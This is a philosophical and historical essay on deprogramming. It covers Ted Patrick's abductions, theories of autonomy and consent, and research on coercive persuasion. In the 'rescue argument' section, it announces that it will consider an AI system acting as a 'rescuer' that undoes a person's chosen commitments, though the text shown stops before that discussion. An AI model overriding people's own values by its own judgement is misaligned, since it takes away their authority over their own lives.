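# Deprogramming and the authority to reverse another person's chosen values

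## What deprogramming was and how its practitioners justified it

Deprogramming was an attempt to make a convert give up a religious group and its beliefs, and it usually began with seizing or confining the person. The practice started in California in 1971, spread across the United States and into several other countries, and had nearly disappeared from North America by the mid-1990s. Most deprogrammings were paid for by parents whose sons and daughters, typically young but legally adult, had joined groups that scholars call new religious movements and the parents called cults. The parents and deprogrammers held that these converts had never really chosen their faith. They argued that the groups had implanted it by coercive persuasion, an alleged process in which social and psychological pressure disables a person's judgement. This is also called brainwashing, thought reform or mind control.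 Critics replied that religious conversion has always looked alarming from outside, and that seizing an adult over it is kidnapping.

Ted Patrick, who invented deprogramming, said that he "rescued" people. In defending the practice, he claimed the authority to undo another person's commitments for that person's own good. Anyone who claims such authority is, in this sense, a rescuer.

### The movements and the families

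The historian of religion J. Gordon Melton, writing in Christianity Today's *New Directions on the Cult Scene*, dated the growth of the movements from 1965, when the repeal of the Oriental Exclusion Act let Asian religious teachers settle in the United States. Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church, first visited that year. Swami Prabhupada, whose followers became known as Hare Krishnas, arrived at about the same time. Both had organisations in place when a religious revival spread across the country in the early 1970s. Other new groups were Christian, including the Children of God, which David Berg, a former Protestant minister, started in 1968 among the hippies of Huntington Beach, California.

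The lawyer LeMoult (1978) argued in *Deprogramming Members of Religious Sects* that the beliefs were less new than the people adopting them. Hindu chanting and "born again" Christianity had long had American followers, but now they were attracting the college-educated children from rich suburbs such as Scarsdale and Shaker Heights.

The groups had fewer committed members than the alarm suggested. Christianity Today's *The Children of God* (1977) put that group's full-time disciples at about 5,000 worldwide, with fewer than 15 per cent, or under 750 people, in the United States. Ranbom's *The Shadowy Empires That Beckon The Young* (1982) reported that the psychologist Margaret Singer, who sided with the parents, estimated that between three and ten million Americans had been involved with any such group at some time. Singer admitted that no exact totals existed.

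Parents began to organise around 1971 with the Parents Committee to Free Our Sons and Daughters from the Children of God, or FREECOG. About 500 parents were working through it by June 1973, according to Angove (1973), in *Who's Saving Who?*. Kent and Szimhart (2002), in *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, date a broader group, the Citizens Freedom Foundation, to 1974 and its renaming as the Cult Awareness Network to 1985. Kropveld and Langone (2013), in *Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement*, were both active in the movement from its early years, and recall that most of the small parents' groups merged into the Foundation in 1979 and that the name changed in 1984. A publicist credited the Foundation with some 10,000 volunteers, but they guess that there were several hundred active families in the early to mid-1970s and well over 1,000 by the end of the decade.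 Most families joined to get a child out, and left once they had succeeded or given up.

### Ted Patrick

Patrick had dropped out of high school and had no training in psychology. In 1971 he was working on community relations for Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, when members of the Children of God tried to convert his son and his nephew. Other families were also complaining to him about the group. He investigated, at one point posing as a recruit, and concluded that the group was "programming" its members, so he called his cure "deprogramming." In 1972 he left his state job to do the work full time.

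Patrick soon received requests about other groups. In 1973, Christianity Today's *Ted Patrick Acquitted* described him taking people out of Jesus-movement ministries, non-Christian groups and secular communes. Christianity Today also reported that by 1977 he had a list of 5,000 suspect organisations. He later took on clients who objected to a relative's politics or choice of partner. He was repeatedly in court throughout these years, with some acquittals and some convictions, and announced his retirement in the early 1980s.

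Nobody knows how many deprogrammings took place. In 1973 Patrick claimed more than 100 successes. In 1980, according to Time's *Judgment for Ted Patrick*, he said that clients had hired him more than 2,000 times, for up to $7,500 a case. The two claims imply about five new cases a week for seven years, part of which he spent in jail, so he was probably either counting his associates' work or exaggerating. Nobody can check his figures because he and his secretary kept no records and did not follow people up, according to an interview with the film-maker Mia Donovan that American Blues Theater reprinted.

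The better-documented figures are smaller. The Freedom of Thought Foundation in Tucson, Arizona, took more than 70 young people out of various groups in little over a year from early 1976. The writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman surveyed more than 400 former members of 48 groups and reported in 1982 that 71 per cent, or nearly 300 people, had gone through a deprogramming. That percentage is a poor guide to converts in general, because the survey drew on the parents' network, where deprogrammed people were most likely to be found.

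### From the seizure to the rehabilitation house

To start a forcible deprogramming, strong men might push the convert into a car, or the family might use a ruse. Angove tells how the parents of a young man named Pat Alexander lured him out of a Christian commune near Los Angeles by promising him a good meal and a shopping trip. They kept the promise, then drove him to a motel, where his father and an uncle stood guard until Patrick arrived. Patrick took away Alexander's Bible, calling it a crutch. Alexander muttered the name of Jesus to shut out the talk and pleaded that he would burn in hell.

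The captors then held the convert in a closed room. LeMoult writes that they limited the convert's sleep and made clear that release depended on a change of belief. "I can stay here three, four months," Patrick told one convert. Most first sessions ended within days, though some captivities lasted more than three weeks. In *Deprogramming*, Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall report that one father told them he was relieved his daughter's deprogramming had taken only 12 hours.

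The deprogrammer, relatives and, above all, former members came into the room in relays. Informants in the parents' movement told Shupe and his co-authors that the most successful deprogrammers were people who had recently been deprogrammed themselves. They knew the group's doctrines and the weak points in them, and they could sympathize with the person being deprogrammed, though some also wanted revenge.

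Deprogrammers relied on argument, which failed if the person kept silent or chanted. Much of the recorded violence seems to have occurred when this happened. A leader of one parents' group recalled that in the early days the team would throw a man down if he refused to talk, and might slap him. The leader said that things had since changed, but not enough.

Sylvia Buford, an associate who helped Patrick in many cases, divided the work into five stages. In the first, the deprogrammer discredits the leader. LeMoult quotes an episode from Patrick's book in which four relatives held down a 20-year-old Hare Krishna while Patrick cut off the tuft of hair that devotees wear. After a fight, Patrick slammed him against a wall and tore up a picture of Prabhupada in front of him. In the second stage, the deprogrammer contrasts the group's teaching with its conduct, such as by asking how a man can preach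 love while he exploits people. Buford called the third stage the breaking point, when the convert starts to listen. In the fourth, the convert voices complaints of his own, and by the fifth he identifies with the deprogrammers and thinks of himself as an opponent of the group.

Wes Lockwood, a Yale student whose parents brought in Patrick in January 1973, later described his breaking point. His captors had taunted him into debating with them. Someone had sent them a newspaper clipping about his church, and Lockwood demanded proof. When Patrick answered that the proof was out in the car, Lockwood began to cry. He decided to pretend that he was free and escape later, but found that once he had started to give way, the rest of his resistance collapsed. The next morning, when his father pressed him for information about another member, he put his arms through a plate-glass window. He later testified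 against his former associates. LeMoult likens Lockwood's collapse to the sudden surrender that victims of Nazi interrogation reported, while a deprogrammer would say that Lockwood's mind had started to work again. His tears and reversal are consistent with both accounts, so they cannot by themselves show which is right.

Rehabilitation followed, often in a house shared with other people who had just been deprogrammed. At this stage former members could drift between their old and new outlooks, which practitioners called "floating", and some returned to their groups. CBS television news showed the deprogramming of Kathy Crampton in 1973. She escaped to her Seattle commune shortly after the team declared success. Some residents of the Tucson centre were not free to leave because they were still under a conservatorship, a court order giving one adult legal control over another whom a judge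 has found unable to manage their own affairs.

Many cases were much milder than this. Kropveld and Langone recall that deprogramming typically involved some degree of confinement but not necessarily abduction, and only about 40 per cent of respondents in the Conway and Siegelman survey reported an abduction. Joseph Szimhart, who became a deprogrammer in 1986, estimates that he worked on more than 300 cases and that perhaps fewer than a tenth began with a forcible seizure. In *Deprogramming*, the psychologist Dubrow-Eichel (1990) describes a milder case that he observed and taped, the five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna devotee he calls Ken. The team first made clear to Ken that he could not leave their car. He soon agreed to stay and listen, and the five deprogrammers then relied on rapport and rarely confronted him. Ken marked his change of mind by asking someone to cut his hair, which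 Patrick had done to another man by force. Dubrow-Eichel had worked as a consultant on deprogrammings and was not a neutral observer, but his account is far more detailed than almost anything else on record.

By the 1980s some practitioners were giving up force. Their new method, which came to be called exit counselling, has the same goal as deprogramming, but the person is free to leave at any time.

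It is hard to say how typical the violent cases were. Kent and Szimhart point out that no one ever surveyed deprogramming styles systematically, so scholars have relied on press reports, popular books and the testimony of people on whom the method failed. At least one widely used document was a fake, a nine-page manual that surfaced in several countries in 1976 and 1977 and recommended withholding food, enforced nudity and sex with the captive. The American Civil Liberties Union received it as genuine shortly before condemning deprogramming. Files that the FBI later seized connected the manual to the Church of Scientology. But Patrick's own book also describes plenty of violence, and it is hard to dismiss as enemy propaganda.

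### Why parents acted

Parents saw their children change quickly and then disappear. Sons and daughters dropped out of college, signed over their cars and savings, and wrote home for more money. A Houston parents' group circulated what it said was a Children of God application form, in which recruits promised to give that organization all their goods and income and to let it open their mail. Daniel Voll's parents, devout Lutherans, told a New York court that after joining a small charismatic fellowship their son had come home less and less, had destroyed his rock records because he feared they would contaminate his younger siblings, and had decided to take leave from Yale.

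Some complaints concerned deceit and exploitation and did not depend on any theory of the mind. Stephen Hassan, once a fundraising captain for the Unification Church, told Ranbom that each member on the street brought in at least $100 a day. Rock bands belonging to The Way International, a Bible-teaching group, played in high schools, often without telling the schools who had sent them. Cynthia Slaughter, who spent two months in the Unification Church before Patrick deprogrammed her, had answered a Denver Post advertisement for people interested in "the betterment of mankind." The woman on the telephone said she worked for something like the Peace Corps.

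Worried parents probably turned to abduction mainly because they had lost contact with their children. Henrietta Crampton, one of the first activists, told Langone that in the early 1970s parents could sometimes visit a group and talk with their children. After a few persuaded their children to leave, groups began to block visits and calls, and some of the parents who were shut out turned to force. Groups also hid members from parents who might abduct them, so each side's actions confirmed the other's fears.

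A 22-year-old Children of God adviser who called himself Micah gave Angove another explanation, saying that parents found it hard to take second place to God. A California Justice Department investigator said he had heard many accusations but seen no proof of anything illegal.

In November 1978, nearly 1,000 people died in the murders and suicides at Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana of an American group called the Peoples Temple. Patrick had already been deprogramming people for seven years. Lucas, in *Cult Awareness Network*, writes that the parents' movement had been in decline since 1976, with infighting and tax trouble, and that the public outcry over Jonestown revived it. Parents could now cite Jonestown as the worst case of what might happen to their children.

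### The rescue argument

Deprogrammers and their supporters defended the practice in pamphlets, interviews and courtrooms. What they said there comes to an argument with six premises:

1. **Origin.** The convert's commitment came from pressure that disabled his or her judgement.
2. **Incapacity.** The convert therefore cannot judge the matter now, and his or her refusal of help does not count.
3. **Restoration.** Deprogramming gives back the person's own judgement and does not install new beliefs.
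4. **Later endorsement.** Once free, the person will approve of what the rescuer did.
5. **Necessity.** The harm is grave, and nothing gentler would prevent it.
6. **Fit rescuer.** Whoever decides to intervene can tell all of this reliably and impartially.

If all six premises hold, the rescuer may seize and confine the convert for the convert's own sake. The next sections cover how well the premises fit the record, and then how the argument changes when the would-be rescuer is an AI system.

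Shupe and his co-authors, who were critics, found the claims about origin, incapacity and restoration at the core of the movement's literature. Its writers compared the groups' methods with those that Chinese captors had used on prisoners in the Korean War, and spoke of "pseudo-conversion". The term also supported a legal argument that freedom of religion was not at stake, because no real conversion had taken place. But incapacity does not follow from origin, since many people acquire convictions under pressure from a family or an army and can still decide things for themselves afterwards. A defender of deprogramming therefore needs separate evidence about the convert's present state. The convert's protests are not such evidence, because a competent believer would protest too.

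Practitioners were emphatic that deprogramming restored the convert. A 1975 pamphlet by W. West denied that it involved any "alternative behavioral programming". The psychiatrist John Clark distinguished a convert's original personality from one that the group had imposed, and told Vermont legislators that deprogramming brought back the original. Without some such claim, the deprogrammer is just a second programmer, as LeMoult thought he was. Buford's fifth stage is awkward for this claim because his sequence ends with the person opposing the group. Someone who had only regained the power to judge might reach any conclusion, and might even return to the group.

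Deprogrammers could point to people who later endorsed what had been done to them. Patrick recorded people after their deprogrammings and played the tapes to the next captive, and grateful former members spoke to the press. Kropveld and Langone, looking back on their own movement, describe its members' reasoning as circular. The members assumed that deprogramming freed people from brainwashing, then took those people's gratitude as proof that they had joined because of brainwashing.

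Defenders of deprogramming considered it necessary partly because they believed converts could not get out by themselves. A former member of The Way told the Citizens Freedom Foundation's 1982 meeting that there was no way of "extricating oneself without deprogramming". In court, defendants argued necessity through the "choice of evils" defence, under which a person may break the law to prevent a greater harm.

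Practitioners hardly argued for the last premise. Patrick said that, given 15 minutes with any young person from any commune, he could show that the group taught its members to worship its leaders. Parents often said that they "were the real experts". Moishe Rosen, the founder of Jews for Jesus, saw a danger in such judgments. In Christianity Today's *And Now—Deprogramming of Christians Is Taking Place* (1983), he remarked that a Jewish psychiatrist could easily believe that a Jew who professed faith in Jesus had been psychologically coerced. Shupe and his co-authors reconstruct how a family might reach its verdict. The parents reason that their child has joined a strange religion, that only strange people would join such a religion willingly, and that their child is not strange, so someone must have tricked or brainwashed the child. A parent can reason this way without learning anything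 about how the group recruits.

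## What makes a commitment a person's own

The premise about origin is that a convert's commitment came from pressure that disabled his or her judgement. This is partly a claim about what happened at a retreat or in a commune, but parents and deprogrammers also meant that a faith with such an origin did not really belong to the person who professed it. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a commitment someone's own, and these accounts differ on whether the typical convert's faith was his or her own.

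### Why so much depends on voluntariness

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. But if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought a bystander may seize him and turn him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a risk, the bystander should warn him and then let him decide, unless he is a child, is delirious, or is in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting properly. Deprogrammers could have applied that last exception to converts, though it also describes many people who are in love.

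Mill thought Mormonism, a new religion in his day, was an imposture, and he disliked polygamy. But he opposed suppressing the Mormons by force as long as dissatisfied members could leave.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a doctrine of soft paternalism. Under this doctrine, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. A fully voluntary choice would come from a competent adult who was free of coercion and subtler manipulation, knew the relevant facts, and was not exhausted or overcome by a passing emotion. Hardly any real choice meets all these conditions, so Feinberg asked whether a choice was voluntary enough, which even a foolish choice can be. He required more voluntariness when the harm was graver or harder to reverse.

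On this view a convert may ruin her own prospects if she does so voluntarily, but if she is not acting voluntarily, holding her back is more like the case of the bridge. Supporters of deprogramming therefore had a strong reason to insist that conversion was involuntary. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, the sociologist Thomas Robbins argued that this was the main attraction of the brainwashing theory. Families, clergy and therapists had grievances about the groups' discipline, money and hold on members, but freedom of religion made it hard to act on those grievances if members had joined freely.

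Feinberg allows brief interference to find out whether a person's choice is voluntary, which might justify stopping a convert for an afternoon to ask whether she knows what she has joined. It does not justify what Patrick did, because he kept holding converts whose answers he did not accept.

### One convert and three kinds of account

Suppose that Nina, a student with few friends, accepts a dinner invitation from a friendly stranger. Her hosts are warm and attentive, and they invite her to a weekend retreat in the country without mentioning that they belong to a religious movement. The retreat follows a pattern that Brown (1991) drew from critics of such movements in *He Who Controls the Mind Controls the Body*. Lectures, singing and group activities fill the day, the guests get little food or sleep, and the hosts discourage questions. Nina stays on, learns in the second week which movement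 runs the retreat, and gives up her degree. Six years later she is still a member. She eats and sleeps normally, knows that her hosts misled her, and says that she would choose the life again.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account concerns only the structure of a person's will. People have first-order desires, such as a desire to take a drug or to pray. They also have desires about these desires, and may want a particular one to move them to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition. His unwilling addict craves the drug, wants the craving not to move him, and takes the drug anyway, so the craving is in a sense alien to him. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it, which makes it his own. Frankfurt later added that the person must be wholehearted, meaning roughly that she is satisfied with the desire and has no active interest in changing it. Nina easily meets these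 conditions. Frankfurt also held that it does not matter what caused a person to identify with her desires, so on his account the retreat has no bearing on whether Nina's commitment is her own.

Gerald Dworkin began from a similar idea and added a condition about influence. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order values. The reflection must also have "procedural independence", which it lacks if someone has subverted the faculties the person reflects with. His examples of subversion include hypnotic suggestion and coercive persuasion. On this account, Nina's devotion is her own if the retreat persuaded her, but not if it lastingly disabled her judgement. Psychologists would have to determine which of these happened.

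Frankfurt's test can seem too easy to pass. *Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025) summarises Alfred Mele's best-known example, in which Beth has a balanced set of preferences and hopes until someone replaces them overnight with the workaholic ones of another person, Ann. Beth now endorses her work as fully as Ann does, so Frankfurt would have to treat the two alike. Mele thinks their histories distinguish them. Ann formed her values using her own capacities to judge and revise them, whereas Beth's new values bypassed hers, and she cannot in practice get rid of them.

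Nina is not much like Beth, because she listened to arguments, made friends and could have gone home on Sunday. Metz notes that real indoctrination is slow, messy and resistible. Even Heaven's Gate, where 39 members killed themselves together in 1997, lost many people during indoctrination and gave some of them money for the journey home. To apply Mele's account against Nina, one would have to show that tiredness and flattery bypassed her judgement, not merely that they influenced it.

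John Christman argued that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her view of how she came to have it. On his 1991 test, a desire is autonomous if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the value after reviewing how she acquired it.

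Nina has reviewed it and thinks a small lie brought her to God. A parent will reply that the movement taught her the standards by which she forgives it. This is a serious problem for Christman's test. If standards learned from a group never count as inhibiting reflection, a thorough enough indoctrination passes the test automatically. But if they always count, nobody who grew up in a tradition can endorse it autonomously. It is probably best to look at what Nina can still do: whether she can seriously consider that she was wrong to stay, read what former members say, and talk to them without panic.

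Some philosophers think that all these tests leave something out, because a person could pass them while believing that she should have no say in her own life. On substantive accounts, some values or ways of living are incompatible with autonomy even if the person acquired them properly. Natalie Stoljar argued in 2000 that women who act on false and oppressive norms of femininity are not acting autonomously, even when they have reflected. Marina Oshana argues that someone whose social position gives her no effective power over how she lives lacks autonomy, even if she chose the arrangement and likes it. For Stoljar and Oshana, Nina's retreat matters less than the life it led to. She is not autonomous if her leaders pick her work, her husband and her reading, and she thinks it wrong to ask why. She may well be autonomous if she keeps her own bank account and argues at meetings.

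Changing the facts about Nina makes the disagreements clearer. Suppose her hosts had been honest and had made her wait a year, but the life required total obedience. Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman could all count her devotion as her own, but Oshana could not. Now suppose the life were easygoing, but Nina had never found out about the lie and would be appalled to learn of it. Frankfurt would still count her devotion as her own, but Christman would not.

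Metz describes a kind of damage that none of these accounts fully covers. Heaven's Gate gave its members a notebook specifying how large to make pancakes and how to cut them, assigned partners to supervise their phone calls, and taught them to speak in the same even tone. Several men volunteered for castration, and a psychiatrist who examined one of them found his wish "authentic, long-standing, and nonpsychotic". Metz argues that such members had learned to stop seeing themselves as competent to decide anything, and to want no preferences of their own. He calls this unlearning agency. It comes in degrees, so someone might lose confidence in her judgement about money but keep it about medicine.

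Metz argues that the harm comes from how members acquire their beliefs, not from the content of those beliefs, so a group with true and ordinary beliefs could do the same damage. But one belief that members acquire is that they are not fit to decide, and the content of that belief clearly matters. His evidence comes largely from former members and from an extreme group, so we can't tell from it how common the damage is. It does suggest that asking Nina whether she still thinks decisions about her life are hers to make would be better than asking whether her doctrines are odd.

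### Force, lies, pressure, visions and childhood

In the public debate, "coercion" came to cover very different ways of acquiring a belief. Robbins cites a 1981 New York bill that listed repetitious chanting and intense peer pressure among the signs of coercive persuasion. He points out that a coerced person, in the ordinary sense, faces an order and a threat and knows he is acting against his will. Recruiters who shower a guest with affection are manipulating him, which may be objectionable but isn't coercion in that sense.

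Force by itself produces compliance. A prisoner who recites a creed to avoid a beating has not acquired a new value. If he later comes to believe the creed, we have to ask how that happened.

Deception can leave a person's ability to reason intact while giving her false information. It undermines any decision that depended on the lie, a point the California Supreme Court later gave legal force in the Molko case. The usual remedy is to tell the person the truth and give her a real chance to leave. If she stays, she has made a new decision, though by then she may have dropped out of university and all her friends may be members of the group.

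That last difficulty, social pressure, works through things the person cares about. Some critics of the movements acknowledged that friendships kept recruits from leaving once they learned the group's identity. Robbins asks in reply whether someone who loves their spouse is a prisoner in the marriage. The comparison is fair for ordinary affection, but it is weaker where a group has cut a person off from everyone else, since refusing then means losing every relationship they have.

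The suddenness of a conversion is poor evidence that the belief is not the convert's own, although it alarmed many parents. A sudden conversion may involve no manipulator. Paul did not deliberate his way to Christianity on the road to Damascus, so if values that bypass deliberation are alien, his faith began as alien. Christman's test more plausibly counts it as his own, since he did not resent the experience and spent decades thinking about it.

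Upbringing is the hardest case for the view that a commitment is a person's own only if they consented to it. A small child doesn't agree to an upbringing and has no developed judgement to bypass. Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to torture people and fully endorses doing so, shows that an upbringing can leave someone unable to tell right from wrong. Metz observes that many converts had ordinary moral upbringings and joined as adults. But the original self that deprogrammers wanted to restore usually held the family's religion, which the convert had never consented to as a child.

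### Delgado's argument about knowledge and capacity

Richard Delgado, a law professor, made the most careful attempt to show that converts had not consented. He published it in 1977 and returned to it often, including in *Limits to proselytizing* (1980). As he summarised it in *Religious Totalism as Slavery*, from the 1980–81 volume of a New York University law review, it runs roughly as follows:

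1. A person validly consents to join a group only if she has knowledge of what she is joining and the capacity to judge it, both at the same time.
2. At first contact her capacity is more or less intact, but recruiters conceal who they are and what membership demands, so she lacks knowledge.
3. Over the following weeks or months, isolation, poor food, lack of sleep, chanting and guilt reduce her capacity.
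4. The group lets her learn the truth only as her capacity falls.
5. She therefore never has knowledge and capacity together, and never validly consents.

Delgado thought courts would discount harms that a person had freely accepted, so showing a lack of consent was a way to make them count. His proposed remedies ranged from compulsory disclosure and cooling-off periods to conservatorships. Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, reports that Delgado favoured hearings without the convert present, after which a court could order 30 days' confinement for deprogramming.

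The argument is clever because it does not require recruiters to overpower anyone on the first evening. It also explains how a person could know everything about her group and still not have chosen it. But it works only if recruitment follows a particular sequence, and Robbins doubted that it did in most groups.

Robbins had visited three of these groups. Anyone who approached the Hare Krishnas, he wrote, would notice that they were a strange and regimented sect, and they screened newcomers for six months. Members of the Church of Bible Understanding wore large buttons with the message to get smart and get saved, and the group's unpleasant features were obvious to anyone who spent a few days around its crowded loft. At a three-day Unification Church workshop in 1974, the hosts played down the link to Moon, but they began religious lectures on the first day, kept men and women apart, and woke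 everyone at seven for exercises. Robbins accepted that the same church's centre at Booneville, California, deceived people more seriously, and thought that critics had generalised from it to all groups. He was a sociologist who already knew who Moon was, so the nature of the workshop may have been clearer to him than to a lonely 19-year-old.

He bases his point about timing on estimates he had heard, all of which put the deception at three weeks or less. Delgado's argument works only if a recruit loses her capacity to consent within that time, without torture or imprisonment. If she still has that capacity when she learns the truth, she can consent then.

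Robbins, in *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, also denied that lack of consent justifies forcible treatment. He argued that it might justify various remedies, but that the convert does not consent to deprogramming either, and only mental incapacity could justify imposing it on someone who has committed no crime. He thought that Delgado's argument rested on incapacity, and that framing it in terms of consent avoided the strict legal tests for treating an adult as incompetent. This seems right. If a salesman tricks a woman into buying a car, she may be entitled to her money back, but her parents are not entitled to confine her until she no longer likes the car.

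Dick Anthony, who often worked with Robbins, attacked Delgado's evidence. He wrote that Delgado relied on popular journalism, often unsworn testimony to a Vermont senate committee, and an article by a doctor whose son was a Hare Krishna and had twice been kidnapped by deprogrammers. According to Anthony, most scholars of the new religions found that converts had motives of their own, such as moral confusion after older religious and political certainties collapsed. Such motives count against the picture of converts as passive recruits, though they don't prove that converts chose freely, since a swindler's victim has motives too.

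Robert Shapiro argued in 1978 that when people subordinate reason to faith, the intensity of their faith should not be used as proof of incompetence. He thought the state could intervene only if specific techniques of involuntary coercion had demonstrably deprived the convert of his own mind. His 1983 article, *Of Robots, Persons, and the Protection of Religious Beliefs*, examined the charge that a convert had become a robot, which he understood to mean that the convert had lost the capacity for independent choice. Brown borrows Shapiro's vocabulary to argue that this sometimes happens, while Robbins cites him to emphasize that people who have undergone coercive persuasion are not necessarily robots.

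Delgado answered his critics, Shapiro in particular, in *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free* (1984). He repeated that deception removes knowledge and coercive persuasion then removes capacity, but he defended deprogramming specifically for members who are "unable to comprehend or surmount" the influences that led to their commitment. This standard concerns a convert's present condition, so it meets Robbins's demand that the argument rest on incapacity. It also makes the argument harder to use, because a family would have to show that the convert cannot now understand or overcome what happened to her. That would be hard to show for Nina, who can describe her own recruitment in detail.

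Delgado had already tried to avoid the question of consent. He conceded that it was "extremely difficult" to decide whether a convert's half-impaired assent was valid. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery outright, so if life in some groups amounted to slavery, it would not matter whether members had agreed to it or praised it. Delgado compared the groups with cases such as one in which an employer forbade a domestic worker to leave and threatened her with prison, but he found the case law inconclusive. He also noticed that opponents of deprogramming could call forcible deprogramming a kind of slavery.

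This is close to a legal version of Oshana's view. It drops the premise about origin, so it would rule out a fully informed volunteer's commitment as readily as a deceived one's. Delgado cited Mill, who held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery. Mill's reason was that a slave gives up all future use of his freedom in a single act, but a convert who can walk out has not done so.

### Monks, soldiers and strict parents

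The civil liberties lawyer Jeremiah Gutman, replying to Delgado, pointed out that respectable religions had published indexes of forbidden books. Critics of deprogramming often made such comparisons. Edgar Schein, whose research on prisoners of the Chinese did much to popularize the term "coercive persuasion", thought the process also occurred in religious orders, fraternities and the army.

On Frankfurt's account, the monk's and the soldier's commitments are their own, as Nina's are. Dworkin said that wanting the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make someone less autonomous. On Oshana's account, a monk who has vowed complete obedience is not autonomous, and she accepts that consequence. On Mele's account, if short sleep and group pressure are enough to bypass a recruit's judgement at a retreat, they are presumably enough in basic training.

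Wrosch (1992), in *Undue Influence, Involuntary Servitude and Brainwashing*, tried to separate the cases by their results. Military discipline overcomes a recruit's will, but a disciplined army is useful. Alcoholics Anonymous may also overcome a drinker's will, but the drinker benefits. She reserved legal remedies for influence that exploits and harms the weaker party. That may be a good rule for lawsuits, but an army's usefulness does not make a soldier's obedience any more his own.

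Delgado also suggested that monasteries, unlike the groups, do not concentrate on weak, depressed or vulnerable people. Robbins replied that all demanding movements attract people without careers, spouses or other ties, because they have less to lose by joining. He would have suspected hypnosis more if the groups had been recruiting contented middle-aged executives with large families.

The requirement of knowledge does better than any of these. Catholic canon law makes a would-be monk spend at least a year as a novice and then at least three under temporary vows before he may take permanent ones. An army recruit knows that he is joining the army and signs before anyone deprives him of sleep. Both can meet Delgado's first premise, while someone who joined a group that hid its name cannot. A strict childhood also fails it, but parents have authority over children on other grounds. The requirement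 therefore gives a principled reason to object to how Nina joined without objecting to how monks do. But this objection applies only to people whom recruiters deceived, and it does not show that a commitment is still not a person's own after six years of knowing the truth.

### Criticising a value that is someone's own

Much of this dispute rested on the assumption that if Nina's commitment is really hers, outsiders have no further grounds to object to it. Serene Khader rejects that assumption in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). The book is about people who seem to accept their own deprivation, such as a woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more.

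Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and had better conditions. An autonomous person can have such a preference. The woman who eats less may have thought hard about her options and made the best bargain available. Khader warns that treating such people as unable to choose makes it too easy to coerce them and draws attention away from the circumstances that limited their choices. She wants outsiders to deliberate with the person, whose answers may show that the outsiders misread her situation.

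A parent could take this approach with Nina without any theory of brainwashing. He could tell her that the group exploits her labour, offer her money and a place to live, and admit that her faith is her own. Khader's view does not permit him to seize her, since it relies on persuasion and better options. He would also have to show that life in the group damages some part of her basic flourishing, such as her health, her safety or her ability to leave, and giving up a degree would not by itself count as such damage.

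## Coercive persuasion: the theory and the evidence for it

Under Dworkin's account of autonomy, whether a retreat like Nina's persuades its guests or disables their judgement is a factual question for psychologists. Deprogrammers and their allies thought psychologists had already answered it. They relied on research from the 1950s into people the Chinese Communists had tried to re-educate, most of them in prisons or camps.

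### Prisoners of the Chinese Communists

Edward Hunter, a journalist who also worked for the CIA, brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 as a translation of a Chinese phrase. In his 1960 paper *Brainwashing*, the psychologist Edgar Schein noted that the word had broadened to mean any technique for manipulating people against their will or without their knowledge. He thought the term fitted the Chinese programme best.

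Many Americans first heard the word "brainwashing" during the Korean War, when captured soldiers signed peace petitions and airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs. *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions* (Biderman, 1957) describes eight types of methods, including isolation, that captors used to wear down Air Force prisoners' resistance and get compliance. The airmen took back their confessions once they were home, as one would expect if they had complied without believing.

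In the larger prison camps, the captors worked in small steps, according to a summary of Schein's findings on the blog Global Dashboard. A prisoner might first admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, then read it to a discussion group or over the radio. Schein found that most of the men collaborated at some point, in ways that seemed trivial to them. Very few changed sides. After the armistice in 1953, 21 American prisoners refused to go home, while more than 4,000 returned.

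The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied a longer and harsher programme, which the Chinese called thought reform. In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, he interviewed 25 Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through thought reform, often at "revolutionary universities". One Westerner was a French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent. His cellmates, who had to prove their own progress, surrounded him and shouted accusations by day, and officials interrogated him by night. He was in chains and went without sleep for about a week. His treatment improved when he began to confess. He then spent months in group study, where he learned to describe his medical practice as a form of spying and exploitation. The authorities released him after more than three years.

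Lifton published his findings in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). Only a handful of the 25 Westerners came out talking like converts. Most were confused and frightened, and in time they returned to something like their old outlook, though few were unaffected. In a late chapter, Lifton listed eight features of what he called ideological totalism, including control over all communication, a demand for purity, a cult of confession, a private jargon, and the claim to decide who deserves to exist. Physical confinement is not one of the eight, so later writers could apply the list to groups that did not lock their members in.

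The other founding study, *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961), examined American civilians released from Chinese prisons. Schein divided the process into three stages. The captors first "unfroze" the prisoner by attacking his picture of himself until he badly needed a new one. He then changed by adopting the standpoint of cellmates who had already changed their views, and the group "refroze" the change by rewarding it. The process depended heavily on captivity, because the prisoner could not get away from his cellmates and expected to be held until he satisfied them. Like Biderman, Schein found that captors could change what people did much more easily than what they believed.

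These are thin data for a general theory. Schein had 15 civilians, and Lifton described only 11 of his 40 subjects in detail. Neither sample was random, and both men met their subjects only after the coercion had ended. But the findings are consistent. Captors who controlled every part of a person's life could make him say almost anything but rarely produced a belief that outlasted his release.

### Extending the theory to people who could leave

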